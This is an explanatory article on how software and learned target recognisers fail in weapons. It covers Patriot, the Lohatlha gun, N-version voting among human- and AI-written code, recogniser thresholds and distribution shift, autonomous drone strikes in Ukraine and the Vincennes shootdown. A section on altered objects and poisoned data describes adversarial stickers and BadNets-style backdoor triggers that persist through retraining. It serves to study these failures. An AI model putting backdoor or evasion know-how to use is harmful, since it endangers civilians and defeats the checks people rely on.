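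Army investigators said the software fault was the most likely reason the battery failed to fire, but that nobody would ever know for sure. The program contained an ordinary coding mistake, which a search for every place that converted clock time could have found. One could also call the failure at Dhahran a requirement error, because nobody had required the system to run for days.

### The Oerlikon accident of 2007

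On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon GDF-005 anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at the South African army's training centre at Lohatlha. The gun, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre weapon that a computer can aim, was at the right-hand end of a line of eight, spaced 20 metres apart. It jammed, and after technicians repaired it, it swung left and fired along the line.

Even the length of the burst is uncertain. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) quotes defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota as telling parliament that one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds in an eighth of a second, an implausible rate for such a gun. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) describes the burst as eight shells in two seconds.

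Suggestions that software was to blame appeared within days. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on air-defence upgrades in the 1990s, told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. He had also heard that Oerlikon, the gun's manufacturer, had warned against fully automatic control. South Africa automated the gun anyway, without Oerlikon's help because the country was under an arms embargo. Young said the inquiry should examine the software that aimed and moved the guns.

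In January 2008 the military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. According to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008), the connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the selector lever for its hand motor had broken. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun abroad, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police investigation also ruled out a software fault.

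The broken parts are better evidence than Young's recollection of another gun a decade earlier. Lekota also said that the guns were in manual mode with their barrels clamped, in which case the software would have had little role. But the public summaries explain only why the gun could turn, not why it fired. The full report might explain this, but it was still unpublished when an opposition party demanded its release in *Release Lohatlha Report*, a statement carried by Politicsweb.

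A mechanical cause is therefore more likely, though not certain, and the accident is a poor example of deaths caused by software. After the board's finding, Young argued that the gun must have lacked end-stops, physical barriers that keep it from turning outside a set arc. End-stops could have protected the other crews whether the fault was in a pin or in the software.

### Voting among separately written programs

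Engineers have tried to build a similarly general protection into software through N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, the computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output. If each of three versions fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and the failures are independent, any pair fails together on *p*² of them. There are three pairs, so a majority fails on about 3*p*² of inputs. If each version fails 700 times in a million, the majority would fail only about 1.5 times in a million.

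In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program for a simple missile-defence system from the same specification. The program had to read up to 100 simulated radar points, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given radius. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

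Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions of the program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

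Students who had never met made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at the program's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle at one of the points could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Even different faults could cause failures on the same input, because some inputs were difficult for everyone.

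Voting among three versions still reduced the average failure rate from 700 in a million for single versions to about 40. But that is more than 20 times the rate expected if the versions failed independently. Voting also cannot correct a mistake in the requirements the versions share. Three programs written to Patriot's 2003 criteria would all have classified the Tornado as a missile.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and some of his former students criticised the experiment for years. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them point by point. The critics said that a UCLA experiment had found only one pair of identical faults among 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that the success of voting depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs, which the UCLA researchers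 had not reported. A NASA-led group measured such shared failures in 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

The critics also called the programming casual and the 200 tests inadequate. But the students had done their own testing first, and their programs failed much less often than those in the UCLA studies that published failure rates. The critics complained too that a short specification left little room for variety. Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA's 64-page specification left even less room, because it prescribed many of the algorithms. Nobody could answer the objection that students are not professionals, but UCLA had used students too.

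Mark Joseph, a former student, argued that a vote among program versions produces a wrong result only if a majority of them make similar errors. If the versions all disagree, there is no output. Knight and Leveson counted that as a failure too, because otherwise a program that always stopped would count as perfectly reliable. In weapons, the effect of having no output depends on the task. A loitering munition that breaks off its attack when its programs disagree hurts nobody, while a missile-defence battery that does nothing lets the missile through. But a decision whether to attack has only two possible answers, so any two programs that get it wrong will give the same wrong answer.

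### Code written by AI

N-version programming has remained rare because it requires writing the same program several times. AI coding agents, which use language models to write, run and correct code by themselves, greatly reduce this work. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

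On average, a single version failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 failed an average of about 416 times each, more than the average single version. When two of the three programs share a fault, they outvote the third even if it is right. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) likewise found that voting among five AI-written programs gave less than half of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, the share fell below 30 per cent.

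AI-written code can enter a weapon through ordinary software work. A programmer asks an agent for a change, the agent edits the files and runs tests, and a reviewer accepts or rejects the result. GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* describes this process at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, where engineers use a model on an internal system to keep weapons data off the public internet. Teams there reject about 70 per cent of the AI's code before it reaches production, which suggests careful review but does not show how many faults remain in the code they accept. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, small and uncrewed platforms, which include many autonomous weapons, are likely to gain most from AI-assisted development because their approval processes are lighter.

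Measured defect rates for AI-written code vary. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45 per cent of AI-written samples failed security tests, and another that found a detectable weakness in 12 per cent of 7,703 files. Interpreting these figures requires a comparison with human-written code. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), an automatic checker flagged 55 per cent of human-written Python samples and 62 per cent of those from the model Qwen, while code from two other models had fewer defects in total than the human code. But the checker also counted untidiness that seldom makes a program fail, such as unused function inputs.

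Studies of real projects find large differences among AI coding agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed changes by five agents and by humans for 90 days after they were merged. On several measures, quality varied more between agents than between agents and humans. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that programmers undid changes by Claude Code 32 per cent less often than human changes, but undid those by OpenHands 34 per cent more often. The agents may have had easier or harder tasks than the humans, which would affect these comparisons, and some faults stay hidden for years.

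Automatic checks can remove many of the faults. Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026), in *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, gave language models 5,000 tasks in C, a language common in embedded computers. The share of one small model's programs with security defects fell from 49 to 19 per cent when the model repaired them using error reports from analysis tools. Today's leading models are far more capable, so the 49 per cent figure is a poor guide to their defect rates. None of these studies measured weapon software.

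The US Department of Defense's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, encourages the use of AI but treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". Developers remain fully accountable for the code, and a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security. The code must go through the same review and security testing as human-written code, or similarly rigorous checks, and reviewers must look for logical errors, subtle bugs and safety problems. Teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.

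Human reviewers might miss a fault like the one at Dhahran because they usually look at the lines that have changed. In Skeel's account, those lines were correct, and the fault was where nobody had added the new routine. An agent that searched the whole program might find such omissions more reliably than a tired reviewer. Reviewers may also trust AI too much. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research in which developers skipped critical review and rated AI-written code as more secure than human code despite evidence to the contrary.

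The instruction's AI rules also do not require different models to write the code and its tests. A model that omits the 180-degree case from a program may also omit it from the tests, and the program will then pass. Formal proof can cover every input, but only for properties that someone has specified.

The instruction does not apply to software developed with research and prototyping funds until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. A drone prototype could therefore reach that point with thousands of lines of AI-written code and no record of which model wrote them. The team would then have to review all of it at once, probably when commanders most wanted the drone.

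## Target recognition learned from data

A reviewer can read code that an AI agent has written, but reading is little help with a learned recogniser. Its rule for telling a launcher truck from a bus consists of millions of numbers, which a training program adjusted until most of the answers were right.

### How training works

Suppose the army with the loitering munition wants its recogniser to distinguish launcher trucks, buses and tractors. Its engineers collect 30,000 aerial photographs, have people label each one by hand, and set 5,000 aside. The recogniser is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns the brightness values in a picture into one raw score for each class. The multipliers in that arithmetic, called weights, start as random numbers, so the network's first answers are useless.

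The training program then runs the network on a photograph of a launcher. If the launcher score is too low, the program calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have improved the answer, and moves the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this many times for all 25,000 photographs. Finally, the engineers run the network on the 5,000 photographs they set aside. If it labels 4,950 of them correctly, they report an accuracy of 99 per cent.

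That figure applies to photographs like those 5,000, which usually come from the same flights, cameras and seasons as the rest.

### What a score of 0.96 means

For one patch of an image, the raw scores might be 6.0 for launcher, 2.5 for bus and 1.0 for tractor. A standard formula called softmax turns them into fractions by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The launcher's fraction is 403.4 out of 418.3, or 0.96.

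The fractions always add up to one, even if the object belongs to none of the classes. A fire engine can score 0.96 as a launcher because it looks even less like a bus or a tractor. Engineers can add a class for "other", but they have to supply examples of it, and no set of examples can cover every object outside the named classes.

A score of 0.96 means a 96 per cent chance only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 96 of every 100 objects with this score are launchers. Calibration depends on how common launchers are. Suppose the engineers found the scores to be calibrated on a collection in which half the vehicles were launchers. A score of 0.96 then meant odds of 24 to 1 in favour of a launcher. Over countryside with one launcher for every 999 other vehicles, the same picture gives odds of 24 to 999, or a chance of about 2 per cent.

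### Thresholds and rare targets

The mission data specify a threshold, the lowest score at which the munition may attack. A low threshold lets the munition attack nearly all the targets but also many other objects. Raising it excludes more of those objects, but also more of the targets.

Suppose a recogniser flags 99 per cent of real targets and 1 per cent of everything else, in an area where one object in 1,000 is a target. For every 1,000 objects, it flags an average of 0.99 targets and 9.99 other objects. A weapon that attacked everything it flagged would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. Patriot had a version of this problem in 2003, when friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles.

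Raising the threshold helps, but at a price. These invented figures are for 100,000 objects, of which 100 are targets:

| Threshold | Targets flagged | Targets missed | Other objects flagged | Share of flagged objects that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.999 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |

At the strictest setting, the weapon misses 40 of the 100 targets, and one attack in seven is still a mistake. If it is to find the other 60 with only one mistaken attack in a hundred, the recogniser can wrongly flag only about six in every million other objects. A few thousand test photographs are too few to establish an error rate that low.

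A recogniser processing video can make a mistake on any frame, and there are about thirty frames a second. If each frame had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, and the weapon attacked after a single one, a bus in view for ten seconds would have a 26 per cent chance of triggering an attack. Designers can average the scores over many frames, which removes momentary mistakes but not one that persists because the bus looks like a launcher from that side.

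A commander can improve the odds of a correct identification more than a programmer can, by choosing where to use the weapon. In a depot where half the vehicles are launchers, 99 per cent of the recogniser's launcher identifications would be correct, rather than 9 per cent, with the same weights and threshold.

### Examples in place of requirements

The British Board of Inquiry could criticise Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles because somebody had written them down. A learned recogniser has no written criteria for identifying its targets. Its written requirement may be only "identify launcher trucks with 99 per cent accuracy", and it has to learn from photographs what counts as a launcher truck.

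A gap in the photographs therefore has the same effect as a missing requirement, except that no document shows it. Suppose every launcher in the collection was parked on bare earth and every bus was on a road. The training program then has no information that the ground is irrelevant. A network that relies on bare earth will pass the test as easily as one that relies on the launcher's shape, so the engineers won't know which they have.

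An inspector can check that the program multiplies and adds correctly, but can't tell from the code how the recogniser would classify a launcher on a road. That depends on all the weights together, and no single weight stands for "has wheels" or "carries missiles". Researchers can work out what some parts of a network respond to and prove limited properties of some networks, but neither method gives an inspector a complete rule to compare with the commander's intentions.

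A recogniser whose weights stay fixed after training doesn't adapt during a mission, and will normally give the same picture the same score each time. However, it is hard to predict its score for a picture that nobody has tried. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), a legal argument for a treaty, describes many AI weapons as "black boxes" that adapt in real time. The "black box" description is fair, but the claim about adapting doesn't apply to recognisers with fixed weights.

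### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a learned recogniser was trained on and those in which it is used. Snow, a new camera or a lower flight path can all cause it. An enemy can also cause it by starting to park launchers under trees.

Some of the clearest measurements come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path and works at night and through cloud. For decades researchers have tested vehicle recognisers on the MSTAR collection of radar images. In the standard test, networks train on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and classify images taken from 15 degrees. Accuracy has been near 99 per cent for several years.

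*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) collects evidence that much of this success comes from the background. The ground around a vehicle produces its own echoes, called clutter, and MSTAR's training and test images contain identical clutter. In one study, removing the clutter reduced a trained network's accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent. Hiding the vehicle but keeping the clutter reduced it to 27 per cent, so accuracy depended almost as much on the ground as on the vehicle.

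The fall to 33 per cent probably overstates the problem, since a vehicle on a blank background is unlike anything in the training images. Replacing the original clutter with different clutter is a fairer test, and closer to what happens when a vehicle drives to another field. In that test, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent. The 2026 paper reproduced the dependence on background with a modern network, over three training runs.

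Heiligers and Huizing, whose work the same paper reviews, found that a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. They also reported 97.2 per cent accuracy for images containing only the vehicle, which shows that the vehicles themselves carry enough information. The network had learned to rely on the ground because it was an easy clue, and the standard test did not penalise this.

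Clutter is only one source of shift. According to the review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), radar image statistics are also highly sensitive to the sensor, the resolution, the viewing angle and whether the images are simulated or real. The difference between simulated and real images matters because armies seldom have thousands of images of an enemy's newest vehicles and may have to use simulated ones. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) studies this difference using pairs of simulated and measured images. It also uses images of two familiar vehicles seen from 30 degrees above the horizontal, where their shadows are shorter. A recogniser that relies on shadows may fail on these images.

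*ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a newer and larger benchmark, tests such changes one at a time, for example a different viewing angle or radar band. This helps engineers find which change causes the errors. In a war, however, the angle, weather, background and enemy camouflage can all change in the same week.

Networks lose accuracy in a similar way on images taken from above. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, trained networks to identify how people used buildings and land from satellite images, and tested them on images from 2016 or later. In the region with the worst results, networks trained only on images from before 2013 were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for networks whose training had included some images from the later period.

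Better data help, but Arthur Holland Michel, then a researcher at UNIDIR, argued that a battlefield will always vary more than the data used to build and check a system. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites this argument in its discussion of Patriot. The alternative is to keep retraining the recogniser. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a Russian product, Mushtra-E, that takes in a unit's own drone footage, retrains the recogniser and sends the new version back to the aircraft. This can keep the recogniser up to date as the seasons change. But each version has new weights, so tests of the old version don't show where the new one fails.

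### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. According to Ukrainian investigators, software was choosing the drone's final target without a human pilot.

The New York Times published the investigation on 24 August. It relies on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the article in detail. It and the other reports cited here are based on the same investigation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

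The drone was a Molniya, a cheap attack aircraft made of plywood and simple parts, with a declared range of up to 40 kilometres. The ordinary version needs an operator and a radio link, which Ukraine can jam. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a new version with a camera and an onboard computer but no control antenna. Ukrainian crews first shot one down within days of the strike. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, and without a link nobody could have called off the attack.

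Investigators found Jetson Orins inside the drones, small Nvidia computers for robots and machine vision that cost a few hundred dollars each. Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs and said it did not sell the modules in Russia but could not trace every resale, as The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports. The unencrypted data on the modules included terrain images, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course without satellite navigation, and code showing which classes of object the drone would attack.

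Operators had sent the drone towards a petrol station. On the final stretch, software whose training had included propane tanks was to pick the exact point to hit. The drone never reached a tank because, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, an apartment building stood in its path. It flew into a wall and exploded close to people who had taken cover below the wall.

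The drone's navigation failed, and these accounts contain no evidence that its recogniser mistook a person or a building for a propane tank. Terrain images can help a drone work out where it is on a map, but to avoid a wall it also needs to know the building's height or distance. It is unclear from the investigators' published findings whether the Molniya lacked a function for avoiding obstacles or had one that didn't work.

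Better recognition and navigation would not have protected bystanders. Protecting them requires a recogniser that can find people and a separate rule, such as breaking off the attack if anyone is within a certain distance of the aim point. The public descriptions of the code mention objects to attack but no such rule. The code might contain one that the investigators haven't described, though it would have made little sense on this mission, since petrol stations in cities usually have people around them. The rule also might not have saved these three, because a forward-facing camera may not show people at the foot of a wall, and a drone about to hit that wall can do little to avoid them.

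If everything had worked, the drone would have blown up propane tanks at a city petrol station, possibly killing more people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". They also chose the petrol station, which created much of the danger to civilians.

This also makes the drone harder to classify than the headlines suggest. Under the US definition, it was autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank that came into view, but arguably semi-autonomous if its software could attack only the tanks at the chosen station, because the operators would then have selected a "specific target group".

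The physical evidence is sound but limited. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the Nvidia module inside each, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. A missing antenna indicates that no operator was steering by radio. The module shows that the drone could have run a recogniser, but it could also have been used only for navigation. The strongest evidence that software chose the target is the code, which the public knows only from the Ukrainian experts' description.

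Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. There may have been earlier ones. CSIS had already concluded that Russia's V2U drone was probably fully autonomous in combat and that Russia kept developing it despite civilian casualties, though casualties can include injuries as well as deaths. V2Us also attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare adviser quoted in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026).

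### The reported test near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have used such weapons earlier, against soldiers. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a single test about two years before. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line, cut their communications link and switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which they searched a set area and attacked any targets they found.

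Nobody watched the attacks as they happened. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded that the quadcopters had killed them, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). Artillery and piloted drones also kill soldiers at the front, so the quadcopters may not have caused these deaths. The account comes from a man who sells drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz nonetheless treats the deaths as established.

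Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If so, the recogniser did little to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The people who drew the boundary did that by choosing an area where they expected only Russian troops. This can work on a stretch of front that civilians have left, for the same reason that a mediocre recogniser does well in a depot full of launchers. It fails if a resident has stayed behind or a Ukrainian patrol has moved forward.

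Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. But according to former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, the country is testing AI target selection in attacks in Russian-annexed Crimea, Meduza reports. By late August there were no reports of deaths from these attacks.

### Altered objects and poisoned data

An enemy can also cause a mismatch on purpose, for example by changing how an object looks or by tampering with the examples before training.

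Simple tricks can fool a system that has learned to recognise people from data. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a trial of such a system by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers trained it for six days on Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it from 300 metres away without being detected, and all succeeded. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. Any human sentry would have noticed them, but the system had been trained only on images of people walking.

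Researchers have also computed patterns that cause a particular wrong label. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The targeted network gave the sign the wrong label they had chosen in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du, Chen and colleagues placed printed patches on or near cars, which made the cars significantly harder for software to find from above.

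These physical results don't automatically carry over to a weapon. Lighting, weather and distance change how a printed pattern appears to a camera. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) found that altered stop signs fooled a detector only at some distances and angles. A pattern made for one network may also fail on another. An enemy who captures the recogniser has an advantage, because he can test disguises on it before using them. The unencrypted Molniya modules may have given Ukraine that chance.

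In digital experiments, researchers alter the image file itself, so distance and weather don't interfere and the effects are larger. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) tested networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. Changes too slight for most people to notice cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 95 per cent to under 5. To do this to a drone, an enemy would have to alter the images between its camera and its recognition software, so the result is better evidence of how fragile such networks are than of the danger in the field.

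The best-tested defence is to include altered images in the training data. In the same experiments, this raised accuracy under attack to 46 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 87 per cent. By 2024, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had reached about 74 per cent accuracy under a standard set of attacks. They estimated that people would score about 90 per cent on such images. These percentages apply to one kind of small change, and a defence against it may not work against other ways of fooling the system, such as a cardboard box.

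Other defences have looked stronger than they were. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by making attacks harder to compute, and the researchers' new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Success against existing attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand an enemy who studies it first.

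Poisoning happens earlier, when someone adds or relabels training examples so that the finished recogniser behaves normally until a chosen mark appears. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this in *BadNets*, again with road signs. Their network read ordinary signs about as well as an unpoisoned one, but classified most stop signs bearing a particular sticker as speed limit signs. In nearly all their tests they added the sticker digitally to image files, although they also fooled the network with a photograph of a real sign.

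An ordinary accuracy test won't find such a flaw unless the test images happen to contain the mark. Retraining doesn't reliably remove it either. When Gu and colleagues retrained their poisoned network to recognise Swedish road signs, the mark still cut its accuracy by 25 per cent on average. This matters for cheap weapons because their builders can save money by retraining a public network on military pictures.

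Armies can record where every training example came from and accept only data they collected themselves. Mushtra-E takes a similar approach by limiting retraining to trusted footage from the user's own drones. This keeps outsiders from inserting files, but an enemy who expects the footage to become training data can still place decoys where the drones will film them.

### Could learned recognisers save civilians?

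People also misidentify targets, often when tired, frightened or short of time. A soldier who thinks a missile is coming has a strong reason to fire before making sure. Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2019 report on AI and civilian harm for the Center for Naval Analyses, argued that an uncrewed system can take the risk instead. It can wait or move closer for a better look, and if the threat is real, the army loses a machine. Brookings considers this a promising way to avoid self-defence errors like Patriot's.

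A recogniser could also be used to stop attacks. Suppose one looks for buses and blocks any attack on them, whether a person or a program ordered it. If it recognises 90 per cent of the buses, it prevents nine out of ten mistaken attacks on them. If it also wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the attacks on launchers, the army can usually try again. Wrongly blocking an attack does far less harm than wrongly starting one, so a recogniser that only blocks attacks can be much less accurate and still be useful.

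Both arguments are sound, but they are about designs that armies could choose, whereas the reported software in the Molniya looked for things to hit. InternetUA points out that nobody seems to know whether the quadcopters near Bakhmut chose targets better or worse than human pilots would have.

To compare the software with experienced pilots, researchers would have to show the same scenes to the pilots alone, to the software alone and to pilots using the software. The pilots should have the briefing, time limit and video they would get in combat, including the video's delays and interference. Someone other than the developer should choose the scenes, from places and seasons missing from the training data. The scenes should include disguised vehicles, surrendering soldiers and civilians in realistic numbers, because a test in which half the objects are targets would understate how many false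 alarms would occur in combat.

Software and pilots should be compared by how many civilians and friendly troops each would have harmed for every real target hit. Accuracy at labelling pictures isn't a substitute, because the Molniya could have labelled every propane tank in Zaporizhzhia correctly and still killed three people beside a wall. The number of attacks matters as well. If software killed half as many people by mistake per attack as pilots do, but was so cheap that an army attacked three times as often, it would kill one and a half times as many.

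## Operators, displays and use outside the design

Most weapons still have a person between the software's output and the attack, and armies rely on that person to notice when the output is wrong. But software can mislead that person even when the code works as its programmers intended.

A display may hide information that matters. If an air-defence screen shows that an aircraft is at 11,000 feet but not whether it is climbing or diving, the operator has to remember the previous altitude and compare the two, perhaps while other people are shouting.

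The crew may also misread which mode an automatic function is in, an error engineers call mode confusion. If a colleague has switched the battery to automatic fire and the operator still expects to approve each shot, the battery can shoot down a friendly jet before anyone intervenes.

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's answer over contrary evidence. For example, an operator might fire at a track labelled "missile" even though it is flying like an airliner. The Patriot crews of 2003, whom the Army had trained to trust the system, were vulnerable to this bias.

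### The Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes hit the Airbus with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with the tracks that the ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded on tape.

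The airliner climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it, and its speed stayed close to 380 knots in the last two minutes. Members of the crew remembered something very different:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude Aegis recorded (feet) | Altitude a crew member recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

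Together, these memories describe a dive, although the aircraft was climbing steadily. Several men recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which Aegis recorded 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the aircraft fell towards the sea.

The crew also mistook the aircraft for an Iranian F-14 fighter, an error that began with mode confusion. The identification supervisor sent IFF queries from a separate unit, which accepted replies only from a chosen area called the range gate. When he selected the airliner over Bandar Abbas, the gate was set there too. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the gate had to be moved by hand, and he left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds.

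During that time, a military aircraft on the ground could have replied in Mode II, a military IFF mode, with a code that the ship associated with F-14s, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal to the ship. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screens. The airliner sent only a Mode III code, which both civil and military aircraft can use, and Aegis never recorded a Mode II reply for the airliner's track.

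Captain Will Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens that showed each track's position, course, speed and label. The screens could not show changes in altitude. To tell a climb from a dive, an officer had to compare successive numbers on a small console readout. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, had pushed in the mid-1970s for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing. He ended up screaming at the boss about it, according to Ding's *Machine Failing*.

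Less than a minute before Rogers fired, an operator began reporting over the headphones that the aircraft was descending, although the operator's own console showed it climbing. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed on the report without checking the same information, which was directly in front of him. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

The false altitude is a poor example of automation bias, because the Aegis data were correct and the crew believed one another instead. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on those data alone.

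Nobody has established why the operator reported a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit what they expect. Fogarty also thought the operator might have read out the decreasing distance and others might have mistaken it for altitude.

Ding describes another possibility, that after the airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131, Aegis gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who asked for 4474 would then have seen the wrong aircraft. Fogarty's timeline shows an operator selecting 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the ship later reported for the airliner. But that aircraft was at 11,900 feet, and Fogarty concluded that no such mix-up had occurred on the data link. An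 upward arrow beside the airliner's symbol would have contradicted the false report, whatever its cause.

Senior officers disagreed about whether that would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this unlikely, because a climbing aircraft could still attack and this one was heading for the ship without answering warnings.

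Events aboard the frigate Sides, 18 miles away, provide some evidence for Crist's view. Two of its operators recalled identifying the aircraft as an Iranian airliner, and its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat. His decision was easier because he was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for his ship. On the Vincennes, one officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

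Aegis was also poorly suited to conditions in the Gulf. Fogarty wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were designed mainly for the open ocean, whereas commercial air routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters. Aegis detected the airliner when it was only 47 miles away, and Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of it and deciding to fire.

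The crew's mistakes also shaped the first public account. Crowe said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and asked the Navy to investigate how to make the IFF gate follow the selected track. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and disciplined nobody, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

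### A touchscreen on the McCain

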